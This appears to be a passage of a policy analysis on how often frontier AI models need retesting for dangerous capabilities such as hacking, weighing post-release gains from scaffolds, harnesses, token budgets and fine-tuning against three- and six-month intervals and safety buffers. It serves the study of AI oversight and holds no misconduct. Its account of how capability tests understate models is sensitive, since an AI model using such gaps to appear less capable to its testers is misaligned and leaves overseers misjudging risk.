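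Such a rerun needs neither the scaling curve nor a way to combine gains, because it tests the enhancements together on the model itself. Like any such test, it gives only a lower bound. It also becomes less informative as the score approaches 50 out of 50, and it can mislead if the new fine-tuning data contains solutions to the exercises. Human trials are the hardest to repeat, because people who have spent two days planning a simulated attack can't come to the same exercise fresh. The developer must recruit new participants, and some of any difference in scores will come from differences between the two groups.

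## How much fixed models have improved after release

The best evidence for choosing a testing interval would come from retesting a model's saved weights six months after release, but few people have published such results. In an analysis separate from the pretraining study described earlier, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that agent scaffolds have a large effect on scores. But they had too few results from different dates to estimate how much scaffolds had improved.

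Most studies of fixed models compare a weaker method with a stronger one at about the same time. They show how much a tester can miss by using the weaker method, but not how fast a model improves after release. A developer who gets a higher score on a retest can easily mistake a better choice of method for six months of progress.

### GPT-4 in its first year

METR (2024) came closest to measuring a rate of improvement. METR's example evaluation protocol recommends a safety margin for later improvements, and METR wanted a rough idea of how large that margin should be. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering hard questions using a browser. METR had not used these tasks to develop the agents.

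METR first tested the raw pretrained model in a simple scaffold that could only run commands and Python code. This agent succeeded about 5% of the time. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded 30% of the time in the same scaffold. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. Together, these changes to the scaffold raised the success rate to 38%.

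These scaffolds roughly follow METR's own progress over the preceding year, so the last 8 points give a rough annual rate of improvement for fixed weights. This rate is shaky because each score has a margin of 6 points either way and the rise was not statistically significant. METR also had access to the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it left out several obvious techniques. The jump from 5% to 30% is much more certain but less relevant here, because part of it came before GPT-4 was on sale and METR had spent only a day or two working out how to prompt the raw model.

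METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent. If this is right, a safety policy could rely on a thorough test of a finished model to stay roughly valid for a while.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a much larger improvement for GPT-4. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real bugs in open-source software, and SWE-bench Lite is an easier subset. GPT-4 fixed 2.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text and put it in the prompt, and 28.3% with CodeR, the best scaffold for GPT-4 at the time. Researchers published the benchmark in October 2023 and OpenAI reported these scores in August 2024, so the improvement took ten months at most. However, OpenAI doesn't give the dates of the runs or the exact version of GPT-4.

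Taken at face value, METR's result is a gain of 4 points in six months and the SWE-bench result is a gain of at least 15. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting points. METR's simplest agent could already run a command, read the result and try something else, whereas OpenAI deliberately compared the worst scaffold on the leaderboard with the best. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also note that many of the scaffolds they studied would have looked far more impressive against a baseline without tools.

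### One model in two harnesses

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by how badly its GPT-5.6 Sol model did on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests every company's model in the same plain harness to keep the comparison fair.

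OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to that harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

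OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar gap in September when it tested the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the same two features that OpenAI had switched on in July. These headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

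Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", so the choice of harness mattered more than any change to the effort setting. In the Standard harness, every lower setting also cost more than the maximum. At medium effort, for example, the score fell to 38.6% and the cost rose from $26,098 to $48,090.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate one model's advantage over another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

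ARC Prize has good reason to keep its Standard harness, because it wants to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. But testers assessing dangerous capabilities should use whatever harness works best, because attackers will. OpenAI already used the better settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so ordinary customers had the more capable system while the benchmark was still measuring the weaker one.

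### Buying a better score

ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark from the same foundation, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. ARC Prize (2025) verified a system from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The system used a refinement loop, which generates candidate solutions, checks them, and uses the feedback to produce better ones. Google released Gemini 3 Pro late in 2025, and ARC Prize verified the higher score by the end of that year.

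An independent researcher soon did better with a system that produces up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). Of these, 21 come from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs receive the grids as text, some receive them as images, and some have to write a program that solves the puzzle. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates' reasoning together and chooses two answers.

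The system scored 72.9%, compared with 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone at its highest reasoning setting. The judges mattered because most candidates often agreed on the same wrong answer on the hardest puzzles. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more grids right than a majority vote would have.

Land built the system over several months using earlier models, assembled the final version with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and submitted it on the 15th. A new model can therefore improve a lot almost immediately, when outsiders put it into software they have already written for its predecessors. A good first test could include this improvement, but a retest six months later would come far too late. Land also combined models from three competing companies. A developer that tests only its own model will miss gains of this sort, which an attacker can get by subscribing to all three companies' services.

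A simpler way to raise a model's score is to let it work longer. Testers usually limit an agent to a certain number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. In 2024, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and its agents had stopped improving by that point. Recent models can make use of many more. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do on cyber tasks. AISI has since run frontier models with large budgets on software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare, and again found that a fixed budget can understate what a model can do.

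Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, describe the pattern mathematically. Across a set of tasks, the success rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens an agent can use in one attempt:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(tokens).

Suppose that b is 8 percentage points for Heron, which completed 20 of its 50 hacking exercises in January. Each tenfold increase in the token budget then adds four exercises. Without any new technique, a budget 100 times larger would have brought Heron to 28, the score at which stronger safeguards were required. The company's verdict in January would therefore have depended on the token budget chosen for the test.

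The straight line describes results across the whole set of tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues found that, on a single task, the number of tokens needed for success falls within a fairly narrow range on the logarithmic scale. A budget somewhat below that range may therefore produce almost no successes, with little sign that a larger budget would succeed.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do with a very small budget. They built an agent on Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available coding model with 32 billion weights, and tested it on 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. The agent got no help from people or stronger models, but it could make more attempts, take more steps in each attempt, revise its prompt after a failure, train on its own successes, or redesign its scaffold.

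The agent solved 58% of the exercises on average in a single attempt. Eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, could raise that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. Revising the prompt after each failure worked best. But the comparison is between one attempt and several, so some of the improvement would have come from simply trying again. Several developers already accounted for this in their tests. According to Wei and colleagues, Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at such exercises when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but did not use the other four methods. Wei and colleagues found no earlier evaluation that had tried the last three.

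The table compares the results. The last column gives the cost of the weaker method and then the stronger one where both are known.

| Model | Test | Scores | Time between methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | METR's agent tasks | 30% to 38% | About a year | Up to 500,000 tokens a task for both |
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% to 28.3% | Ten months at most | Not given |
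| Qwen2.5-Coder | Hacking exercises | 58% to over 81% | None | Under $36 in total for the stronger method |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% to 54% | Weeks | $0.81 to $31 a puzzle |
| GPT-5.2, then combined with two other models | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% to 72.9% | Two weeks at most | $1.90 to $38.99 a puzzle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% to 38.3% | None | About a sixth of the output tokens |
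| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | ARC-AGI-3, unpublished games | 62.7% to 98.6% | None | $26,098 to $17,332 for the whole test |

Only the two GPT-4 results cover a long enough period to suggest a rate, and the rates they suggest differ by a factor of about four. Both results are from before developers trained models to reason at length. The gains of 20 points or more since then took weeks or no time at all. It would be wrong to treat GPT-6 Astra's 36 points as a day's progress or to spread Poetiq's 23 points over the six months until a scheduled retest, because in both cases the better method was available around the time of the model's release.

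### New techniques or a weak first test

A model may score higher on a retest because researchers have found better techniques since the first test, or because the first testers did not use techniques that already existed.

The second explanation is realistic. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, before Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy, and best-of-N is older. If Anthropic had added both at the next scheduled test and the scores had gone up, the rise would have reflected what the earlier tests had missed, even though it would have looked like several months of progress.

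The same is true of much of Heron's improvement. The new instructions, fine-tuning and tools required no new ideas, and a determined team with enough time and money could have tried them all in January.

Rerunning the original setup as a control can't show how much of the improvement comes from new techniques and how much from existing ones that the first test missed. To separate the two, the developer needs a third run, using the January weights with the best methods available in January. Suppose Heron completes 20 exercises with the original setup, 26 with the best methods of January, and 29 with the best methods of July. Of the nine additional exercises, six come from methods the first test missed and three from new techniques.

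This division is imprecise. By July the staff know which of January's many techniques work on Heron and will pick those, so the middle run will probably do better than any real team could have done in January. Some progress also consists of learning how to use a particular model. In Land's experiments, choosing a poor text format for the grids reduced performance by about 10%, and he had to compare nine formats, all of which already existed, to find the best one.

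The explanation doesn't change the immediate decision about safeguards, but it does affect how long the interval between tests should be. If new techniques caused most of the rise, the developer should test more often or keep a larger safety buffer. If the first test was weak, the developer should put more work into each test, as Anthropic intended when it moved to a six-month interval.

Newer methods can also lower a score. In METR's study, two popular open-source scaffolds, including AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. A developer that retested with a popular scaffold and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Trying several scaffolds and keeping the best result is safer.

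Sometimes a score rises because the test has changed, even though the agent has not. OpenAI had 93 software developers check problems from SWE-bench because it suspected that some were impossible to solve. They flagged 61.1% of these problems because the grading might reject correct solutions. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o fixed 16% of the bugs in the original set and 33.2% in the cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified.

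A test can also become too easy because its answers become public. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had called the cleaned-up benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one. Retesting saved weights offers some protection, because the model can't have seen anything during pretraining that was published afterwards. But that protection fails if the model has a browser during the retest and the solutions are online.

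### From benchmarks to dangerous tasks

Of these tests, only the hacking exercises measure a dangerous capability. Questions and reasoning problems made up 61% of the weight in METR's set and cybersecurity made up 2%, so an agent could have become much better at hacking with hardly any effect on the average.

METR thought that dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement than the tasks it tested, because OpenAI had probably done less to optimise GPT-4 for them. This is plausible, because a company that sells a coding assistant has already made most of the easy gains in coding, but nobody has spent years improving the same model's advice on how to poison someone. An outsider who tried might still find easy gains there.

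But many of the large gains come from software built for one benchmark. ARC Prize described the refinement systems it had seen in 2025 as domain-specific. Poetiq later claimed a score of 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, though not on ARC Prize's official unpublished puzzles. According to The Decoder, Poetiq had not trained the model or adjusted its system for it, but an observer objected that the approach was specific to the benchmark and might not transfer to real problems.

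Some of the success of Poetiq's loop may also depend on the model's familiarity with the benchmark. One version of Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in the puzzle grids, although ARC Prize's prompt had not mentioned colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of similar data in training. The loop may have used knowledge that a model would lack in a less popular field.

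ARC Prize suggests that current systems can reliably automate a task if the model has knowledge of the field and the task gives feedback that the system can check. Hacking often meets both conditions. An intruder who gets into a computer knows that the method worked, and Wei and colleagues argue that this makes hacking especially suitable for self-improving agents. METR's tasks allowed only one submission and gave no feedback on whether it was right. This probably partly explains why METR found a small gain and the Princeton study found a large one, although the two studies also used different models.

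Even in hacking, the gain from repeated attempts depends on the target. An attacker who has a private copy of a program can try again as often as the budget allows. A live service may lock the account after a few failures, so the attacker gets only one real chance. Wei and colleagues measured first-attempt success separately for that situation. They recommend separate risk assessments for the two kinds of target and advise testers to increase the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off.

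Biological weapons fit the conditions less well. A laboratory experiment can take weeks to fail, and the failure may not reveal which step went wrong. A loop that checks hundreds of candidate answers in an afternoon would have no experimental results to check them against, so the gain from Poetiq's system is poor evidence about biology. The gain from keeping a model's reasoning between steps is somewhat better evidence, because access to earlier reasoning is useful on any long project.

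The best technique in one field can also do poorly in another. Having the model revise its approach after failures was the best method in the hacking study, but Land found that iterative refinement made his system worse, because later attempts became too much like earlier ones. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method on a public benchmark will also be the best in a test for dangerous capabilities.

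Ordinary benchmarks can miss improvements as well as exaggerate them. For example, the automated biology tests of Claude Opus 4.5 hardly showed the gain that appeared in its human trial. That comparison involved a new model, so it doesn't measure how fast a fixed one improves, but it is still a good reason to repeat at least some human trials with the latest tools, even when the automated scores have barely changed.

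## Whether three or six months fits the pace of gains

The few dated retests of fixed models don't give a reliable rate of improvement, so they don't show how long a developer can safely wait between tests. But we can still calculate how fast post-training gains would have to be for three or six months to be too long, then check whether anyone has measured progress that fast.

### The break-even rate

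Suppose post-training enhancements multiply a model's effective compute by r each year, at a steady pace. After T months they have multiplied it by r^(T/12).

How much is too much depends on the limit a developer sets. Anthropic's fourfold rule is a natural choice, because it shows how much growth in effective compute the company accepted between full assessments. A dangerous ability is just as dangerous if it comes from a better scaffold instead of a larger training run, so there is little reason to tolerate a bigger step from post-training. The model reaches the limit exactly at the end of the window when r^(T/12) = 4, which gives a break-even rate of

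r = 4^(12/T).

A model improves fourfold in six months if its yearly improvement factor, r, is 16, and in three months if r is 256. If post-training gains are slower than the rate for the chosen window, the next test falls due before the model has improved fourfold.

These figures apply only if the developer finishes testing on the day the window closes. Anthropic aimed to decide within about a month, and customers could keep using an existing model in the meantime. Including that month makes the windows seven and four months long and lowers the break-even rates to about 11 and 64.

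The break-even rate depends on the limit as much as on the window. In 2023 Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need a test after every doubling of effective compute. With that limit of 2x, the break-even rate is only 4x a year for a six-month window and 16x for a three-month one, or about 3.3x and 8x with the extra month.

### Published rates of progress

Only two of the available estimates cover post-training alone. Anthropic informally estimated a threefold gain a year, which it multiplied by 4.2 for growth in training compute and 2.8 for better algorithms to get 35-fold a year overall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, points out that Anthropic gave no reasoning for the threefold figure. Lifland and colleagues drew a trend of tenfold a year through published techniques, but it ranged from fourfold to fortyfold when they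 changed one assumption. Over six months, threefold a year comes to 1.7-fold, tenfold to 3.2-fold and fortyfold to 6.3-fold.

By Anthropic's figures, effective compute excluding post-training grew about 12-fold a year, or fourfold in just under seven months. A developer that kept up with this average pace would have reached Anthropic's fourfold trigger at about the same time as its six-month one. A three-month trigger would nearly always have come before the fourfold one.

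Most researchers estimate how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given level of ability, without separating post-training from other causes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first estimates how much a model's capability score rises with training compute, using three families of Llama models (Meta's openly available models) whose training method stayed the same within each family. It then attributes the gains that compute can't explain to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold a year among the most capable models, and ninefold among the models that made the best use of their compute.

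Both figures are fragile because the first step uses only twelve models. The sixfold estimate becomes fourfold with the slope from the Llama 2 family alone, and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrives at much higher numbers by a simpler method. Scher chose a dozen levels of performance on an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less and less training compute, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell each year. The median rate was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with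 an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

The rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on Scher's post took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable and blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. Scher removed both and got rates of 44-fold and 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that explanation. The commenter still expected the method to overstate progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models use more compute when they answer. Even so, their own forecast for one benchmark level over the following year worked out to about 13-fold.

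Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The author warns that his guess might change from day to day for arbitrary reasons. The table shows how much a model would improve at each rate in three and six months, with and without a month for testing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | 3 months | 3 + 1 months | 6 months | 6 + 1 months |
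|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Post-training only | 3x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, most capable models | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.4x | 2.8x |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, most efficient models | Mostly pretraining | 9x | 1.7x | 2.1x | 3.0x | 3.6x |
| Epoch AI | All software progress | 10x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 3.2x | 3.8x |
| Scher, median | Catching up with earlier models | 16x | 2.0x | 2.5x | 4.0x | 5.0x |
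| Scher, overall view | Catching up with earlier models | 20x | 2.1x | 2.7x | 4.5x | 5.7x |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models | 60x | 2.8x | 3.9x | 7.7x | 10.9x |

A three-month interval keeps gains within the fourfold limit at every rate in the table, even with the month for testing included. A six-month interval keeps them within the limit at rates up to tenfold a year, though at tenfold the testing time brings them close to it.

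The uncertainty around each rate matters more than whether the central figure is above or below 4. Epoch AI's interval is symmetrical around 10 on a logarithmic scale. If its guess follows a bell curve on that scale, the true rate has about a 35% chance of exceeding 16, the break-even rate for six months, and nearly a 50% chance of exceeding 11, the break-even rate for six months plus testing. For three months plus testing, the break-even rate is 64, and the chance of exceeding it is about 7%. The bell curve is an added assumption, and the guess also covers pretraining, so the chances for post-training alone should be lower.

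*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three lower estimates: an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a guess of roughly fourfold a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate based on prices. At these rates, a model would gain no more than about twofold in six months. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first is about the compute for training models and the last is about the cost of running them.

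### Using the total as a ceiling

Most of these rates combine post-training with improvements that can't be applied to a finished model. Learning to choose better pretraining data, for example, helps a developer's next model but doesn't change Heron's weights. The combined rate might therefore be an upper limit on post-training gains. If total software progress is tenfold a year and none of its parts makes models worse, post-training can't contribute more than tenfold, and six months is short enough.

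Progress from post-training could be much smaller than total progress. Epoch AI argues that better data probably explains much of the progress that researchers used to credit to algorithms. Another part comes from changes such as the switch to transformers, which save more compute in larger training runs. Neither improves an existing model's weights, unless the better data is used for fine-tuning.

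Scher's figures are even further from measuring the improvement of a fixed model. As a check on the trend, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months after the first and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace equivalent to the compute needed falling around 40-fold a year. That pace matters for how soon small groups will be able to train dangerous models, but Qwen2.5-72B itself didn't improve during those months. Newer models can also learn from the outputs of older ones, which makes catching up faster than moving ahead.

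A ceiling is safe, though, only if the total includes all the gains that matter, and these totals don't. Epoch AI says existing estimates don't fully capture post-training, partly because developers publish so little about the compute they use for it. Its guess of tenfold allows for the missing part by judgement rather than measurement.

Gains from new scaffolds are especially easy to miss, because researchers rarely retest last year's model with this year's agent software. *A Rosetta Stone* also acknowledges that benchmark scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the compute used for each answer, and that these often differ from real use. The totals, like any general index, can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill.

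So the ceiling is reasonable for a model's average improvement on ordinary tests, and it supports the view that six months was not a reckless rule of thumb for the whole field. It gives much weaker support for leaving a particular model untested in a particular dangerous domain, because the data may leave out the best new technique in that domain.

### Measuring the window in task length

Task length is another possible scale besides compute. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering and research, so the measure suits hacking and automated AI research better than biology.

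METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the best models' time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At the fastest rate, horizons double in about three months and quadruple in six. METR's earlier work had suggested a doubling time of about four months from 2024, at which horizons would grow 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six.

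These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's limit, because four times the compute doesn't produce four times the horizon. The fits in *A Rosetta Stone* allow a rough conversion. Multiplying training compute by F raises the capability score by 0.168 × ln F, and raising the score by 1 multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69. Four times the compute therefore raises the score by about 0.23 and multiplies the horizon by about 2.4.

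On that conversion, a horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches the equivalent of a fourfold step in about three and a half months. This takes five months if the horizon doubles every four months, and eight months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days. A three-month interval is short enough in all three cases, but a six-month interval is too long for the two recent trends. However, the horizons come from successive new models, many of them trained with more compute than the last, so the trends overstate how fast a single model improves.

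The conversion depends on two uncertain fits. A fourfold step could correspond to anything from 1.8 to 2.8 times the horizon, depending on which Llama family the first fit uses. The estimated doubling time also changed when METR added longer tasks and corrected or removed faulty ones, falling from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, although most of the models were the same. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and more than halved that of one version of GPT-4.

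The recent pace may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending, because a developer can't scale up a large part of its budget as quickly as a small one. If this is right, post-training gains were unusually fast in the years when Anthropic had a six-month clause, and a fixed window would have allowed more progress between assessments then than in slower years.

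### Gains that arrive in jumps

All of this assumes steady growth, but post-training gains are uneven. The clearest example is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1.

*A Rosetta Stone* gives GPT-4o a capability score of 1.77 and o1, at its highest reasoning setting, 2.28. The difference of 0.51 is close to the 0.55 that the best models usually gain in a year. It corresponds to about 20 times the training compute using the paper's central slope, and to between 13 and 70 times using the slopes for individual Llama families. Epoch AI separately estimated the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold, with a wide range. All of these central figures are well above fourfold.

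No calendar rule can keep a sudden tenfold jump within a fourfold limit. Suppose such a jump is the only post-training advance in a given year. The whole gain comes on one day, but the formula spreads it evenly over the year, giving 3.2-fold for six months and 1.8-fold for three, both below the limit. A shorter window would not make the jump smaller, but the jump would be measured sooner.

If a jump is equally likely to come at any time within a window, the average delay before the next test is half the window. The delay averages three months and can reach six with a six-month window, while with a three-month window it averages a month and a half and can reach three. Testing adds another month in either case. The main benefit of a shorter window is therefore that a developer relies on an outdated result for less time.

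A developer that makes the gain itself knows at once and can test the new model before releasing it. The difficult case is a model that another company has already tested and still has in service. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to come close to o1 within months while using less training compute. Anyone with a copy of an older model's weights would then have known that such training worked, and roughly how well, possibly before a six-month reassessment window had closed.

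METR's results for the Claude models show that progress can look uneven even within one company's products. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had a time horizon of 86 minutes. Opus 4.1 reached 114 minutes in August, Sonnet 4.5 reached 122 in September and Opus 4.5 reached 289 in November. Smooth growth from May to November would have put the September model at about 200 minutes. Instead, most of the measured gain came in the last eight weeks. The intervals around these figures are very wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5, so part of the unevenness may be noise. Each step was also a new model. Still, extrapolating from the May and September results would have badly underestimated the November result.

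A developer might try to detect such changes and shorten the window when progress speeds up. *A Rosetta Stone* tests a similar approach on simulated data in which capabilities start improving twice as fast on a certain date. With moderate noise, its statistical method takes two to three months to detect the change. The method also raises false alarms in 38% of simulations in which nothing changes. Applied to real results, it placed a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the paper's criterion of a twofold change.

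Trend-watching takes two to three months to detect a change, which is most of a three-month window, so it can't replace a three-month schedule. It could help a developer on a six-month schedule by prompting a test around halfway through. But the method uses many new models to detect changes in the whole field's progress, so it would miss an excellent scaffold published for one of them.

### Safety buffers between tests

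Testing always lags behind improvement, so a reassessment schedule needs a safety buffer as well as an interval. A large buffer can make a long interval safe, but even a short interval can't help much without a buffer.

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic set its safety margin and testing interval together. Evaluations triggered a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level, and tests came after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Anthropic intended this remaining margin to let training continue during evaluations.

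Post-training gains that the company's compute measure missed would have used up the same remaining factor of 1.5. Gains of about fivefold a year would use it up in three months, and gains of 2.25-fold a year would use it up in six. Anthropic's own informal estimate of threefold a year lies between these rates. At that pace, a new model just short of triggering either rule would still have been inside the buffer with the three-month clause, but could have been outside it with a six-month clause. Even with the three-month clause, it would have had less room for continued training than Anthropic had planned. This is a worst case, in which compute and post-training both grow as far as the rules allow. A model whose pretraining has finished has the whole sixfold buffer for post-training, enough for gains of 36-fold a year with a six-month window.

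Version 2.0 and its successors have no fixed buffer, so nobody can repeat this calculation for them. The company wrote in the changelog that it removed the buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs. That is a fair reason, since nobody knows how much compute would make a model dangerous, and it is therefore hard to say that a set of biology questions triggers at a sixth of that amount. But the same ignorance is also an argument for a larger buffer, or for more frequent tests, until the science improves.

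The informal forecasts that Anthropic required in each comprehensive assessment replaced the buffer. One advantage of a forecast over a fixed factor is that it can differ by domain. Staff who know that several teams are building better hacking agents can allow more room for gains in hacking than in biology.

Forecasts are also easy to get wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes predicting AI software engineering abilities for the end of 2026 and finding the predictions much too conservative a month later. At the time of the forecast, the best model on METR's tasks had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A safety team shouldn't rely heavily on its informal estimate of progress over the next six months when someone at the organisation that measures the trend can be so far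 off after one.

The distance to a threshold also determines how long a developer can wait. If a model would need B times its effective compute to reach the threshold, and gains come at a steady rate r, it gets there after

T = 12 × log B / log r months.

Heron scored 20 out of 50 in January, and a score of 28 would have triggered stronger safeguards. On the curve used earlier, solving eight more exercises is equivalent to using about nine times the compute. If post-training gains are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute each year, Heron would take more than eleven months to reach 28, so a test in July looks early enough. If it had scored 26, the gap would be equivalent to only 1.7 times the compute, and Heron would close it in less than three months at that rate, or about six months at threefold a year. A single interval for every model therefore tests some sooner than necessary and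 others too late.

Heron nevertheless passed 28 by July, because methods the first testers missed would already have brought it to 26 in January. Most of the apparent buffer therefore did not exist. A buffer has to cover gains from methods the last test missed as well as from those people invent before the next one.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes close to making the interval depend on the buffer. Google sets alert thresholds on its early-warning tests to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level (the company's term for a capability threshold) before the next risk assessment. If the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. Google also says it could consider improvement after an assessment when judging whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough.

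In principle, this is a better design than a fixed number of months, because a developer that expects faster progress can test earlier or act at a lower score, whichever is easier. But Google doesn't state how large the buffer is or what rate of progress would make it inadequate, and it says only that it "may" respond. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google should have concluded that its buffer was too small, whereas they could easily tell if Anthropic had let eight months pass between full assessments.

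SaferAI's comparison of company policies found that this kind of vagueness was normal. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

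The median score was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers setting thresholds. A company that copied the best practice from every competitor would have scored 39%, the lowest such score of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for this work may still be under development, whereas companies can borrow much of their governance from other industries.

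All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. This is a serious problem for choosing an interval, because the break-even calculation needs a limit. Anthropic does give a number, a factor of 4, but it never showed that a fourfold increase was a small enough step to be safe. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a low score may still test often enough and leave enough room, but outsiders can't tell from its policy.

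### Frequent tests or thorough ones

A developer with limited staff has to choose between frequent and thorough testing. It can use the same arithmetic to judge when more thorough testing justifies a longer interval.

Suppose a test understates what a model can already do by a factor e in effective compute, because the testers missed some methods. Just before the next test, the model's real ability exceeds its last score by

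e × r^(T/12).

Moving from three months to six multiplies the second factor by r^(1/4), which is 1.3 for gains of threefold a year, 1.8 for tenfold and 2.8 for sixtyfold. The longer interval is better if the extra time lets testers reduce e by a larger factor than this.

More thorough testing could plausibly make up for a longer wait. The six exercises that Heron's testers missed in January are equivalent to about 5.3 times the compute, far more than the extra improvement from a longer wait at any of the rates in the table. In earlier sections, better software raised real models' scores by 20 points or more within weeks of release, which also suggests that a weak test can miss more than several months of new techniques would add. Given these numbers, Anthropic's decision to give its teams more time looks more defensible than it did from the calendar alone.

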